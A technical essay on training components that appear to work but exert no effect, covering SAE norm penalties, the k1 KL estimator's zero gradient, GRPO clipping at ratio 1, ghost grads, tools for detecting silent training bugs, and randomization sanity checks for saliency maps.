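Fixing every direction at length 1, the usual remedy, closes the loophole. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), for example, the training program rescales the directions, which are the columns of the decoder's weight matrix, after each step. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), from April of that year, describe an alternative that leaves the lengths free and puts them into the penalty:

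λ Σᵢ |zᵢ| · ‖dᵢ‖

If the strengths fall to a tenth and the directions grow tenfold, each product stays the same, so rescaling no longer pays.

The two remedies allow the same solutions. After training, the Anthropic team moves the length of each column into the encoder, which gives an SAE with unit-length columns, the same predictions and the same penalty. Yet the team believed that the new penalty was the most important improvement in its training setup. If that is right, the benefit must come from how training proceeds, as with the gated SAE. However, the team had not ablated every change, so its belief is an informed impression.

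Fixing decoder columns to length 1 can disable the decoder part of an L2 weight penalty. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds an L2 penalty on both the encoder and the decoder weights. If every decoder column has length 1, the decoder's share of the penalty equals the number of latents, whichever way the columns point. This share is constant and has zero gradient, so only the encoder's share affects training. The paper notes this and warns that the same penalty weight may behave differently with and without the constraint.

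Top-k SAEs need neither remedy because they have no L1 penalty. Instead, they keep the k strongest latents for each input and set the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* calls the unit-length constraint optional for them, but keeps it because it slightly lowers the reconstruction error.

The lengths of decoder directions also matter after training, because a direction of length 10 used as a steering vector at strength 1 changes the activation ten times as much as one of length 1. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) therefore recommends recording decoder norms whenever researchers compare dictionaries. Researchers can judge sparsity by counting the active latents, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues do, because rescaling does not affect the count.

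### A KL penalty with an average gradient of zero

In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. To stop the model from drifting too far, developers often penalize its KL divergence from a reference model, usually a copy from before RL. If π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to a response y, the divergence is

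KL = the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over responses y from the trained model

The KL divergence is an average over all possible responses, which are too many to enumerate, so developers estimate it from samples. The simplest estimate, called k1, is the log-ratio of the sampled response. On average, k1 equals the KL divergence exactly. But Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that adding k1 to the loss and differentiating it produces a gradient that is zero on average.

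The proof takes two steps. The reference model is fixed, so the gradient of the log-ratio is ∇log π(y), which equals ∇π(y)/π(y). Averaging over samples multiplies each term by π(y), which leaves

Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The software wrongly treats the samples as fixed, although changing the parameters also changes which responses the model generates. Accounting for this gives the correct gradient, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) · ∇log π(y).

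A model that chooses between two tokens, A and B, illustrates the difference. Its probability of choosing A is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where the logit s is the only parameter. The model has p = 0.8 and the reference has p = 0.5.

- The model draws A 80% of the time. The log-ratio is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, and the derivative of log p with respect to s is 1 − p = 0.2.
- It draws B 20% of the time. The log-ratio is log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92, and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −p = −0.8.

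The k1 gradient averages 0.8 · 0.2 + 0.2 · (−0.8) = 0. The correct gradient is 0.8 · 0.47 · 0.2 + 0.2 · (−0.92) · (−0.8) ≈ 0.22. This is positive, so gradient descent lowers s and moves p back toward 0.5. The k1 calculation doesn't use the reference probability of 0.5, so an easy test is to swap in a different reference model, which would leave the k1 gradient unchanged even for a single sample.

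Two other estimates are in use. One, k2, is half the square of the log-ratio. The other, k3, adds π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 to the log-ratio, which leaves the average unchanged and usually reduces the noise. In the two-token example they give the following results:

| | Average value | Average gradient in s |
|---|---|---|
| Exact KL divergence | 0.193 | 0.222 |
| k1 | 0.193 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.172 | 0.222 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 0.300 |

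An estimate can thus have the right value but the wrong gradient, or the reverse. The k3 gradient is the gradient of the KL divergence with the two models swapped. Tang and Munos call its regularizing effect incidental, because it comes entirely from the term meant to reduce noise.

In the simplest experiment, with 100 options, following the k1 gradient increased the KL divergence, probably because the random steps carried the model away from the reference. Another experiment used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on maths problems. With k1, the model drifted furthest from the reference for the reward it gained, whatever the weight of the penalty. The k3 gradient did about as well as the correct one in this experiment, where the model stayed close to the reference, but much worse when the smaller model was supposed to imitate a 70-billion-parameter reference model.

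### Zero on average can still do harm

A gradient that averages to zero adds noise to every update. In the two-token example, the k1 gradient from a single sample has a standard deviation of 0.4, almost twice the size of the correct gradient.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the effect by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with k1 in the loss at four weights between 0.05 and 1. If the term did nothing, every run should have resembled one without a KL penalty. Qwen's run at a weight of 0.05 did, but Qwen became unstable at a weight of 1, and Llama became unstable at every weight except 0.1. Shah and colleagues suggest that the added noise may explain the instability. Chance probably also played a part, since Llama's stable run had neither the smallest nor the largest weight.

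The same log-ratio, k1, works if the program subtracts it from the reward instead of adding it to the loss. RL multiplies the reward by ∇log π(y), which turns k1 into the correct gradient. Training with k1 in the reward was stable and performed better than the common choice of adding k3 to the loss. With a weight of 0.05, Qwen's relative gains in accuracy were 6.21% on maths tests and 19.06% on science questions unlike the training problems. Llama gained more on maths (15.94%) than on science (3.65%).

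Asynchronous training, in which the model learns from responses that a slightly older version generated, gives the clearest evidence that k1 in the loss fails as a constraint. In Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs, training was unstable without a KL penalty. Adding k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss stabilized it, but adding k1 to the loss did not. With old samples, k1 in the loss can even move the model away from the reference. Suppose the older version of the two-token model had p = 0.7. The k1 gradient then averages 0.7 · 0.2 − 0.3 · 0.8 = −0.10, so gradient descent raises p from 0.8, further from both the older version and the reference.

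*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. On Sudoku puzzles, the reward with k1 fluctuated sharply and then collapsed to zero, while k2 gave stable training and the highest reward. The k3 run stagnated, but Ou and colleagues attribute this to the exponential in its formula, which becomes unstable when applied to whole responses.

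Developers can easily overlook a KL penalty that exerts no pressure, because the logged k1 value is correct and many models train well without any KL penalty. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) omits the penalty from its GRPO experiments for the second reason.

### Clipping when the ratio is 1

A constraint can also be correct in every formula and remain inactive because its condition never holds. PPO and its variant GRPO, two of the main RL algorithms for language models, use clipping to stop the model from changing too much on one batch of responses. For every token, the program computes the ratio r between the token's current probability and its probability under the model that generated the batch. The token's contribution to the update is

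M · A · r · ∇log π(token)

The advantage A measures how much better the response scored than expected. In GRPO, the other responses to the same prompt set the expected score. The clipping mask M is 0 if A is positive and r exceeds 1 + ε, or if A is negative and r is below 1 − ε. Otherwise it is 1. Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token in a response with positive A had a probability of 0.50 when the model generated it. If updates raise the probability to 0.55, r is 1.1 and the token still counts. At 0.62, r is 1.24, so M is 0 and the token no longer counts.

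The ratio therefore determines which tokens to clip. It is also a factor in the formula, where it serves as an importance weight that corrects for the responses having come from an older version of the model. At the first update on a batch, the current model is the one that generated the responses, so r = 1 for every token, and neither the importance weights nor the clipping has any effect. If the program makes only one update per batch, this is true throughout training, and the algorithm reduces to REINFORCE, a much older and simpler method.

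A run that relies on clipping can fail when the clipping has no effect, as Zhang, Kim and colleagues found in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training with two updates per batch was stable. With one update per batch, the reward rose and then collapsed, and the model drifted far from the reference. A small KL penalty did not prevent the collapse. The one-update runs also used twice as many prompts per update, so clipping was not the only difference. But removing clipping from the two-update runs made them unstable too, which supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation that the one-update runs collapsed because clipping had no effect.

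Ratios most commonly differ from 1 during a second or later update on the same batch. They can also differ in asynchronous training, or when the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. If the program mixes the two sets of probabilities, r can differ from 1 even at the first update. A common method avoids this mismatch by recomputing the old probabilities with the training software, which took roughly 15% of the compute per step in Zhang and colleagues' setup. With only one update per batch, the ratios computed this way are always 1.

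### Dispensable weights and necessary clipping

When ratios do differ from 1, the importance weights and the clipping can both affect training, and an ablation can separate their effects. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using responses from outdated versions of the model. They kept the clipping mask and replaced the importance weight r with 1. The reward curve was nearly identical to GRPO's. When they also removed the clipping, training collapsed. A second experiment, with a Llama model on the use of software tools, gave similar results.

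The weights may matter so little partly because clipping already keeps most ratios near 1. If a ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the weight changes that token's contribution by at most a fifth. But this cannot be the whole explanation. When Yao and colleagues widened the clipping range to 0.4–3.0 and still left out the weights, the model learned faster and remained stable, except in a stress test that used only responses from before training.

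Zhang and colleagues ran the same ablation on Countdown with two updates per batch. Removing the importance weights barely affected stability and only slightly slowed the improvement in reward, but removing clipping caused severe instability. Two GRPO variants, DAPO and GSPO, also trained stably without the weights. In a third variant, Dr. GRPO, removing clipping did no visible harm within 300 steps, perhaps because its updates are smaller. That may be too few steps to tell. The researchers extended their one-update runs to 800 steps because those runs collapsed later.

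The importance weights can thus be dropped in these settings, but they are not redundant. Yao and colleagues give an example where omitting them gives the wrong answer. Three options have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and an old model chose them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, for an average reward of 0.58. Without the weights, the update to each option is proportional to its reward minus the average, multiplied by how often the old model chose it. These products are −0.174, 0.132 and 0.042. If the samples keep coming from the old model, training settles on the second option, although the third is better.

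Zhang and colleagues also propose a constraint that can act when r = 1. Their method skips any response to which the current model gives a geometric mean probability above about 0.86 per token. With one update per batch, training stayed stable for all 800 steps. Skipping the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so the benefit depends on which responses the method skips. Because the method doesn't need the old probabilities, an epoch took 2.85 hours instead of 3.37, which the paper reports as an 18% gain in speed.

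### A penalty on discarded activations

The top-k SAE shows how easy it is to conclude wrongly that a penalty exerts no pressure. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) adds an L1 penalty on the activations that a top-k SAE discards. The penalty seems to do nothing. The decoder never receives the discarded activations, so lowering them cannot change the reconstruction of that input. After training, the kept activations were almost the same, on average, as without the penalty.

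Yet the latents became easier to interpret on both of the paper's measures. Jacquier and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on the outputs of three image models, using two datasets and three values of k. Their main measure, the monosemanticity score, captures the similarity among the images that activate a latent. The average score rose in all 18 combinations, while R² for the reconstruction never moved by more than 0.005. The gains varied a lot. With k = 32 on Open Images, the score rose from 0.189 to 0.290 for one image model but only from 0.536 to 0.546 for another.

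The penalty can have this effect because a latent uses the same encoder weights for every image. Suppose a latent for dogs also responds weakly to wolves. On most wolf pictures the SAE discards the response, but the penalty still adjusts the encoder weights to make it weaker. The latent then misses the top k on another wolf picture where it would otherwise have barely made it. The pictures that activate the latent become more uniform, even though its response to dogs hardly changes.

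Jacquier and colleagues chose the penalty strength that maximized the monosemanticity score on separate validation images, which favours their method somewhat, but the score improved over a broad range of strengths. They did not tune for a second measure, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class. It also improved for all three image models, rising from 0.244 to 0.384 in the best case. Both measures describe which images activate a latent, so neither can establish that the latents better reflect how the image model works.

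The penalty applies only to latents that the SAE selects for at least one image in the current batch. Other latents get no gradient from the reconstruction error, so nothing would oppose the penalty and it could switch them off permanently. When Jacquier and colleagues dropped this restriction, the number of dead latents in one SAE rose from 40 to 2,514. Reconstruction suffered much more, and monosemanticity peaked at a lower value, when they extended the penalty to the activations that the SAE keeps.

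Jacquier and colleagues trained a linear probe to classify images from the SAE's strongest latents. Its accuracy was about the same with and without the penalty, however many latents they gave it. An ablation that measured only probe accuracy and reconstruction at the usual k would have missed the penalty's benefit and made the penalty look dispensable.

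## Tests of running code

A program can leave out a component even when the formulas behind it are correct. Measurements on the running program can catch this error, which algebra misses because it deals only with the method on paper. Some of these measurements take only seconds.

Two typical bugs mentioned earlier are a layer that the program never calls and an optimizer that lacks the last layer's parameters. Two others also raise no error. A stray instruction can block the gradient in the middle of the network, so the layers before that point are never trained. A language model can also ignore its attention mask, the input that marks which positions contain only padding, so the padding affects its output.

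### Checks on a single batch

Gwardys describes a library, torchtest2, that needs only a model written in PyTorch (the most widely used deep learning framework) and one batch of data. It runs up to 18 checks, which took a median of one second per model. Four of the checks cover the bugs above.

- **Gradient flow** computes the gradient of every trainable parameter. A parameter with no gradient at all has no connection to the loss, so the check fails. A gradient of exactly zero only triggers a warning, because designers often set a layer to zero at the start on purpose, and this temporarily blocks the gradient to other layers.
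- **Parameter change** takes one optimizer step and compares every parameter before and after.
- **Optimizer coverage** compares the model's parameters with the optimizer's list. It also recognizes an optimizer that belongs to a different copy of the model.
- **Input dependency** tests whether each input affects the output. For ordinary numbers it uses gradients. Word indices and masks have no gradient, so for them it shifts the values from one example in the batch to the next and looks for a change in the output.

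The gradient checks need a single number to differentiate. If the user supplies no loss, the library multiplies each of the model's outputs by a random number and adds up the results. A plain sum would fail for a model that ends in a softmax, because the outputs add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so every parameter would appear to have no effect. With outputs of 0.8 and 0.2 and random numbers of 0.5 and −1.3, the total is 0.14, and it changes when the outputs change.

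These checks found idle components in published code. Three models in Hugging Face's library (YOSO, MRA and CPM-Ant) gave the same output whatever the attention mask contained. In MRA, the matrices that produce the queries and keys also received no gradient. A fourth model, FNet, failed the same check, but this is harmless because FNet has no attention by design.

### Injecting bugs on purpose

To measure how often the checks work, Gwardys took 103 healthy models from public libraries and injected each of 17 kinds of bug into every model that had the necessary parts, which produced 1,411 buggy models. An additional modification that changed nothing served as a control. Gwardys counted a bug as detected only if the tool flagged the buggy model and passed the healthy original.

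The table compares torchtest2 with three alternatives. The original torchtest, from 2019, mainly checks that every parameter changes after one step. The training monitor checks 100 steps for symptoms such as vanishing gradients or a loss that does not fall. Practitioners commonly advise checking that the model can overfit a single batch, and the last column covers this test.

| Injected bug | torchtest2 | torchtest | Training monitor | Overfitting one batch |
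|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer never called | 96% | 82% | 77% | 0% |
| Gradient cut | 96% | 82% | 76% | 0% |
| Last layer missing from optimizer | 96% | 82% | 77% | 5% |
| Half of the input ignored | 96% | 5% | 11% | 8% |
| Attention mask ignored | 93% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Dropout active after training | 3% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| All 17 bugs | 78% | 44% | 43% | 24% |

Gwardys had already corrected torchtest2 in response to false alarms on these 103 models, which could have inflated its results. A second test therefore used a frozen version on 191 models from architecture families not used to develop it. Torchtest2 again detected 78% of the bugs, compared with 40% for torchtest and 48% for the training monitor. It raised no alarms on the control beyond those it had already raised on the healthy model.

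The first three rows understate how sensitive the older tools are. Torchtest and the monitor flagged every buggy model in those rows, but they scored lower because they also flagged 18% and 23% of the healthy models, whereas torchtest2 failed only 4%. Torchtest2 has a clear advantage on ignored inputs and masks, since the other tools don't check for them. It scored low on dropout, which randomly switches off units and should normally stop after training. Some designers leave dropout on deliberately, so torchtest2 only warns about it. If warnings count, it detected 73% of these cases.

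A check on an untrained model can also make a working component appear to do nothing. In MobileBERT, a small language model, the attention mask changed the outputs by only about one part in a million before training, and torchtest2 wrongly reported that the mask had no effect. In all, torchtest2 failed 14 of the 191 unseen healthy models with at least one of three random seeds. Eight of these findings were correct, five were false alarms, and one came from the reduced size of the test model.

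The 78% applies to bugs inside a model, and most real silent bugs are elsewhere. Gwardys went through 28 PyTorch bugs from Stack Overflow that other researchers had reproduced. Thirteen crashed the program, six were questions rather than bugs, and nine were silent. A test on a model and one batch could in principle detect only three of the nine. The other six included a running loss that was never reset and inputs that were shuffled separately from their labels. In a second collection, of 18 silent training errors, such a test could detect only three. The library flagged all five of the detectable bugs that Gwardys could port.

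### Rules from runs that work

The second collection comes from *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which introduces TrainCheck, a tool that monitors the whole training program. TrainCheck records function calls and the state of the model and optimizer during runs that work correctly, often tutorial examples. From these records it infers invariants, which are rules that should hold throughout training. For example, a call to the optimizer's step function must change the model's parameters.

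Many rules hold only under certain conditions, so TrainCheck compares the cases where a candidate rule held with those where it failed, looks for a condition that separates them, and discards the rule if it finds none. For example, large models often run on several GPUs, with most layers split between them. The rule that weights are identical on all GPUs fails for the split layers, and in one set of records it failed 38 times for every time it held. But it always holds for the few small layers that every GPU stores in full.

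This conditional rule catches a bug from the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. A component of the training program clipped large gradients, but for the small shared layers it was active on only the first GPU, so the copies of these layers slowly diverged. The loss looked normal, and the developers noticed the problem only after 10 days, while investigating another error. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug, clipping first took effect in the second training step, and TrainCheck reported a violation in the third. It had inferred the rule from a run on two GPUs.

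Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors, and it caught 18 within one training step. Detectors that monitor the loss, accuracy and gradient norm caught two, both extreme cases in which the model stopped learning. TrainCheck missed a wrong step count that ended training early and a fault in the code that saves the model.

TrainCheck also helped diagnose an open bug report about a model that stopped learning when its user moved to several GPUs. The user had created the optimizer before the multi-GPU software replaced the model's parameters, so the optimizer kept updating the old ones. With rules from a single example program, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 52 were genuine. Of the 48 false alarms, 26 flagged missing calls to ReLU, which did not apply to this model. False alarms become rarer with more examples, and the false positive rate stayed below 2% with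 rules from five or six similar programs.

TrainCheck learns its rules from working examples, which is a serious limitation for anyone testing a new method, because a new component has no earlier runs to learn from. One of the 20 errors involved a special kind of layer that appeared in only one of 15 available tutorials, so rules learned from a random selection of tutorials would usually miss it. TrainCheck also stores only a short fingerprint of each array of numbers, so it can detect that the weights changed, but not by how much.

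It also cannot follow code that has passed through PyTorch's compiler, which rewrites a model to run faster and sometimes introduces silent errors. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong outputs from compiled models accounted for 19.2% of PyTorch's high-priority issues over one year. Five testing tools together detected only 33.8% of the bugs in the paper's benchmark. A researcher who plans to compile a model should therefore compare its outputs before and after compilation.

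### Updates that disappear in rounding

The size of a change matters because a component can have a gradient and be included in the optimizer but still learn almost nothing. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a system that Amazon uses to validate language model training. In one setup, 92% of a sample of weights kept exactly the same value after an optimizer step that should have changed them, even though the loss looked normal.

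The cause was rounding. The program stored the weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with only two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. The learning rate was 0.000005, and Adam's steps are typically about as large as the learning rate, so a weight of 0.02 rounds back to its old value after a step. The next step starts from the same value and is rounded away too. At this learning rate, only weights smaller than about 0.002 can move. A check for any change in a weight matrix would pass, because some of its weights did change.

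Plumbline detects such faults by comparing each part of a training run with an independent, more precise calculation of the same step. It found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, across three training frameworks and five models. At least 16 of the silent ones occurred in runs that had passed the system's own checks for stable training.

Any comparison of this kind has to distinguish a fault from ordinary rounding. To measure the effect of rounding, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, run a trusted single-GPU version of the program twice, the second time with inputs that differ by about one rounding error, and record how far the results diverge at each layer. If a multi-GPU version differs from the single-GPU version by much more than that, it probably has a bug. The method takes one training step, whereas one of the bugs they studied took 4,000 steps to produce a 3% gap in the loss.

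### Ghost grads

None of these tools routinely tests whether each term of a loss has its intended effect. Torchtest2, for example, checks the gradient of the total loss, so it can miss a penalty that contributes nothing if the main term still produces a gradient. The history of one loss term from SAE research shows that even a term's inventors may misjudge what it does.

An SAE often contains dead latents, which never activate. A dead latent cannot recover by itself, because its ReLU is always off and passes back no gradient. In January 2024, Anthropic introduced an extra loss term, "ghost grads", to revive them:

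1. Compute the SAE's reconstruction as usual, and call the part of the activation that it misses the residual, r.
2. Run the dead latents alone, with an exponential function in place of the ReLU, so that they have a gradient. (A latent counted as dead if it had not activated for 2 million tokens.)
3. Scale their combined output g to half the length of r, and compute the error ‖r − g‖².
4. Rescale this error to equal the SAE's normal reconstruction error, and add it to the loss.

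Anthropic reported that the resulting SAEs had very few dead latents, often none. With the same number of live latents, they performed at least as well as SAEs trained with Anthropic's earlier remedy. The method required roughly twice the compute.

The logged value of this term doesn't show whether the term works. For a single activation, ‖r − g‖² is 0.25‖r‖² if the dead latents point exactly along the residual, 1.25‖r‖² if they are perpendicular to it, and 2.25‖r‖² if they point the opposite way. The last step then rescales the term to equal the reconstruction error in all three cases. This rescaling also hides mistakes. *A note on ghost grads* reports a subtle mistake in a couple of independent implementations, which added the decoder's bias to g. The dead latents then have to compensate for the bias as well as fit the residual, but the logged value still equals the reconstruction error.

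In February, Anthropic reported that a bug in its implementation had marked every latent as dead for the first steps of training, so the ghost grads term had acted on all of them. When the team fixed the bug, the training loss (excluding this term) got worse. The term had therefore helped by acting on latents that might have been healthy, and at least part of its benefit must have come from something other than reviving dead ones, perhaps from a better starting point for the whole dictionary. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not understand well why or when the technique helps. The team still considered ghost grads a big improvement for one-layer language models, but initial experiments on larger models showed little difference.

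By March, Anthropic had fixed other bugs and made other changes to its training, and several earlier improvements, including ghost grads, no longer brought a meaningful gain. Anthropic left ghost grads out of its April training setup. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, so the term would have had little to act on, and Anthropic had seen no improvement in loss from it. The notes are informal and give no figures for the loss comparisons, so readers can't tell from them how much ghost grads originally helped, or how much of that help came from the bug.

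### A routine for loss terms

Three measurements would catch most loss terms that do nothing, and they work for new terms that no earlier program contains.

**The training program can log the gradient norm of the term relative to that of the main loss.** It computes the two gradients separately, with the term's weight included, and records the ratio of their norms for each group of parameters. Doing this every hundredth step adds little computation. A ratio of zero for one group, such as the decoder weights, means that the term has no direct effect on that group's gradient.

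A small ratio is harder to interpret. Suppose the main gradient has length 1 but points in a random direction at each step, while the term's gradient has length 0.01 and always points the same way. After 10,000 steps of equal size, the random contributions add up to a length of about √10,000 = 100, and the steady ones to 0.01 · 10,000 = 100. Averaging the gradients over many batches before computing their lengths therefore helps. It also exposes a term like the k1 penalty, whose gradient is zero on average but not on individual batches.

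**The program should log the share of steps on which a term's gradient is nonzero.** A share of 0% means that the term is inactive, as clipping is when the program makes only one update per batch. If the term depends on a condition, the program should also log how often the condition is met. For ghost grads, this is the share of latents marked as dead, and a value of 100% at the first step would have revealed Anthropic's bug. A low share doesn't prove that a term is useless, because a safeguard may matter only on a few unstable steps.

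**Retraining with a loss term's weight at 0 and at 10 times its original value tests whether the term does anything.** Each setting needs several random seeds, because a difference between settings means little unless it exceeds the difference between seeds. The comparison should cover both the overall score and the property the term is meant to improve, such as the number of dead latents.

If setting the term's weight to 0 changes the result, the term does something, though possibly for a different reason than its designers thought. If the result changes only at 10 times the usual weight, the term can have an effect, but its usual weight is too low to matter. If the result never changes, either the term does nothing or the metric doesn't detect its effect.

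With Adam, multiplying the weight of the ghost grads term by 10 leaves the updates to dead latents almost unchanged, even if the term works well. Dead latents receive gradients only from this term, so Adam's rescaling cancels the factor of 10. In such cases, only the run with the weight set to 0 is informative.

The test should also use models of the size the researcher cares about. Going by Anthropic's February results, a test on one-layer models alone would have made ghost grads look like a big improvement.

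## Random-weight tests of saliency maps

A saliency method can be implemented correctly and still produce maps that depend little on what the network learned. An edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no model, outlines the bird in a photograph, so a saliency map with the same outline can look like a good explanation of the answer "bird" without reflecting anything the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests that destroy what the network has learned and check whether the map changes. Random-weight controls for SAEs follow the same logic.

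### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight randomization test compares a trained network's saliency map with the map from a null model, which has the same architecture but random weights. In the cascading version, researchers randomize the output layer first, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input. For Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, this took 17 steps. Another version randomizes a single layer and leaves the others trained.

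In the label randomization test, researchers shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network on them until its training accuracy exceeds 95%. This network has memorized the labels, so its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. If its saliency maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot explain how images relate to labels. For example, a map that stays the same when researchers retrain a network on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses reveals nothing about the diagnoses.

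Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps in four ways. Two use Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly the maps rank the pixels, with one using signed scores and the other absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth measure uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) to compare the directions of local edges. To learn what a low value looks like, the researchers compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise. The average for each measure was within 0.002 of zero.

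### Which methods passed

The plain gradient and GradCAM, which produces a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient with much cleaner maps, failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the GradCAM map. In one example, a network estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones, and its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map of a network with completely random weights.

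Part of this result came from a bug in the original code, which kept guided backpropagation maps identical even when early layers changed. The bug may also have affected the X-ray comparison. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed it in *When Explanations Lie*. With their own code, randomizing the last layer still left the maps identical, but randomizing early layers changed them. Guided backpropagation is therefore insensitive only to the later layers.

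Gradient times input and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, had mixed results. After randomization, their maps still showed the bird and the rank correlation of absolute scores stayed high, but the correlation of signed scores dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

Multiplying by the input explains the difference. Suppose four pixels have values 0, 0, 1 and 1. With gradients of 3, −2, 1 and −1, the scores are 0, 0, 1 and −1. With random gradients of −1, 4, −1 and 2, they are 0, 0, −1 and 2. Both maps highlight the last two pixels, but with opposite signs. The same applies to LRP-0 in ReLU networks, where it equals gradient times input.

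### Guided backpropagation redraws the image

Guided backpropagation computes the gradient as usual, except that it also sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) prove in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that this change makes the method approximately reproduce its input in a random network with one convolutional layer.

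1. A hidden unit sees a small patch y of the image through a filter w, and affects the output through a weight v. If w · y is positive, the unit is on and contributes v · w to the gradient for that patch. Otherwise it contributes nothing.
2. In a random network, v is negative as often as positive. For the ordinary gradient, the contributions therefore have no preferred direction, and the map is noise.
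3. Guided backpropagation drops the units with negative v. It adds up positive multiples of filters that all point to the same side as the patch.
4. Random filters are equally likely to point in any direction, so their components perpendicular to the patch cancel. The sum points along y, and the patches together form the image.

For example, take a patch of two pixels and eight filters of length 1, spaced 45 degrees apart. The four filters that are on lie at 22.5 and 67.5 degrees on either side of the patch. If each has v = 1, their sum points in the direction of the patch and has length 2.61. The result doesn't depend on which class the map is supposed to explain.

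The reconstruction works well because convolutional filters are small. A filter covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 weights, and Nie and colleagues estimate that around 1,000 such filters are enough for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, every unit takes the whole image as input. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, such a network produced a worse reconstruction than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

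After training, guided backpropagation reconstructs only part of the image. Many first-layer filters learn to respond to edges, so flat areas drop out of the map, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. The map looks convincing because it outlines the object. Nie and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16, a standard image classifier. They altered a photo of a panda imperceptibly until the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map hardly did.

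### The rank-one result

Sixt and colleagues found that several other methods also ignore the later layers, for a different reason. These methods use the z⁺-rule, which passes relevance backward only along positive contributions. The rule is the extreme form of LRP's γ-rule, and Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop also use it. It fails because of a property of matrices without negative entries.

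1. At each layer, the rule multiplies the relevance vector by a matrix Z. All entries of Z are positive or zero, because the rule discards negative contributions.
2. The map is the product Z₁Z₂Z₃…Zₖ times the relevance at the output, with Z₁ for the layer nearest the input.
3. Each column of Z₁Z₂ is a sum of the columns of Z₁ with non-negative weights, so it lies between them. The columns of Z₁Z₂Z₃ lie between those of Z₁Z₂, and so on. With every layer, the columns become more alike.
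4. In the limit, all columns point in the same direction c, and the product has the form cgᵀ. A matrix of this form has rank one.
5. Multiplying cgᵀ by any vector v gives c times the number gᵀv. The later layers determine only this number. Researchers normalize maps before displaying them, so even the number disappears, except possibly for its sign.

A small example shows how fast this happens. Suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix, with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). After one layer, the relevance is (0.7, 0.3) if it all started at the first unit and (0.4, 0.6) if it all started at the second. After two layers, the results are (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48). After five, they are (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430), so the map is almost the same wherever the relevance started.

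Negative entries can prevent this convergence. If each layer's matrix has columns (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), the difference between the two results doubles at every layer. The theorem also requires, for instance, that no column shrinks to zero and no two columns end up perpendicular. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. Convolutions with small windows converge more slowly because distant parts of the image mix only gradually.

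To measure the effect in real networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at the last layer with two random vectors and passed both back to the input. For almost every method with modified backward rules, the two results reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. In one case, maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photo differed by a total of only 0.000371 over all pixels. The results did not converge for LRP-0 or for DeepLIFT, which compares the input with a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When the researchers removed this influence, DeepLIFT's results converged too, which supports their explanation.

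Few people had noticed the problem, and Sixt and colleagues suggest three reasons. First, nobody knows what the correct map looks like, so it is easy to attribute a strange map to the network rather than the method. Second, the standard image collections mostly show one kind of object per picture, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. Third, ignoring the later layers may do little harm in some applications. For example, Alzheimer's disease affects the whole brain, so small local features in a scan are enough to explain the diagnosis.

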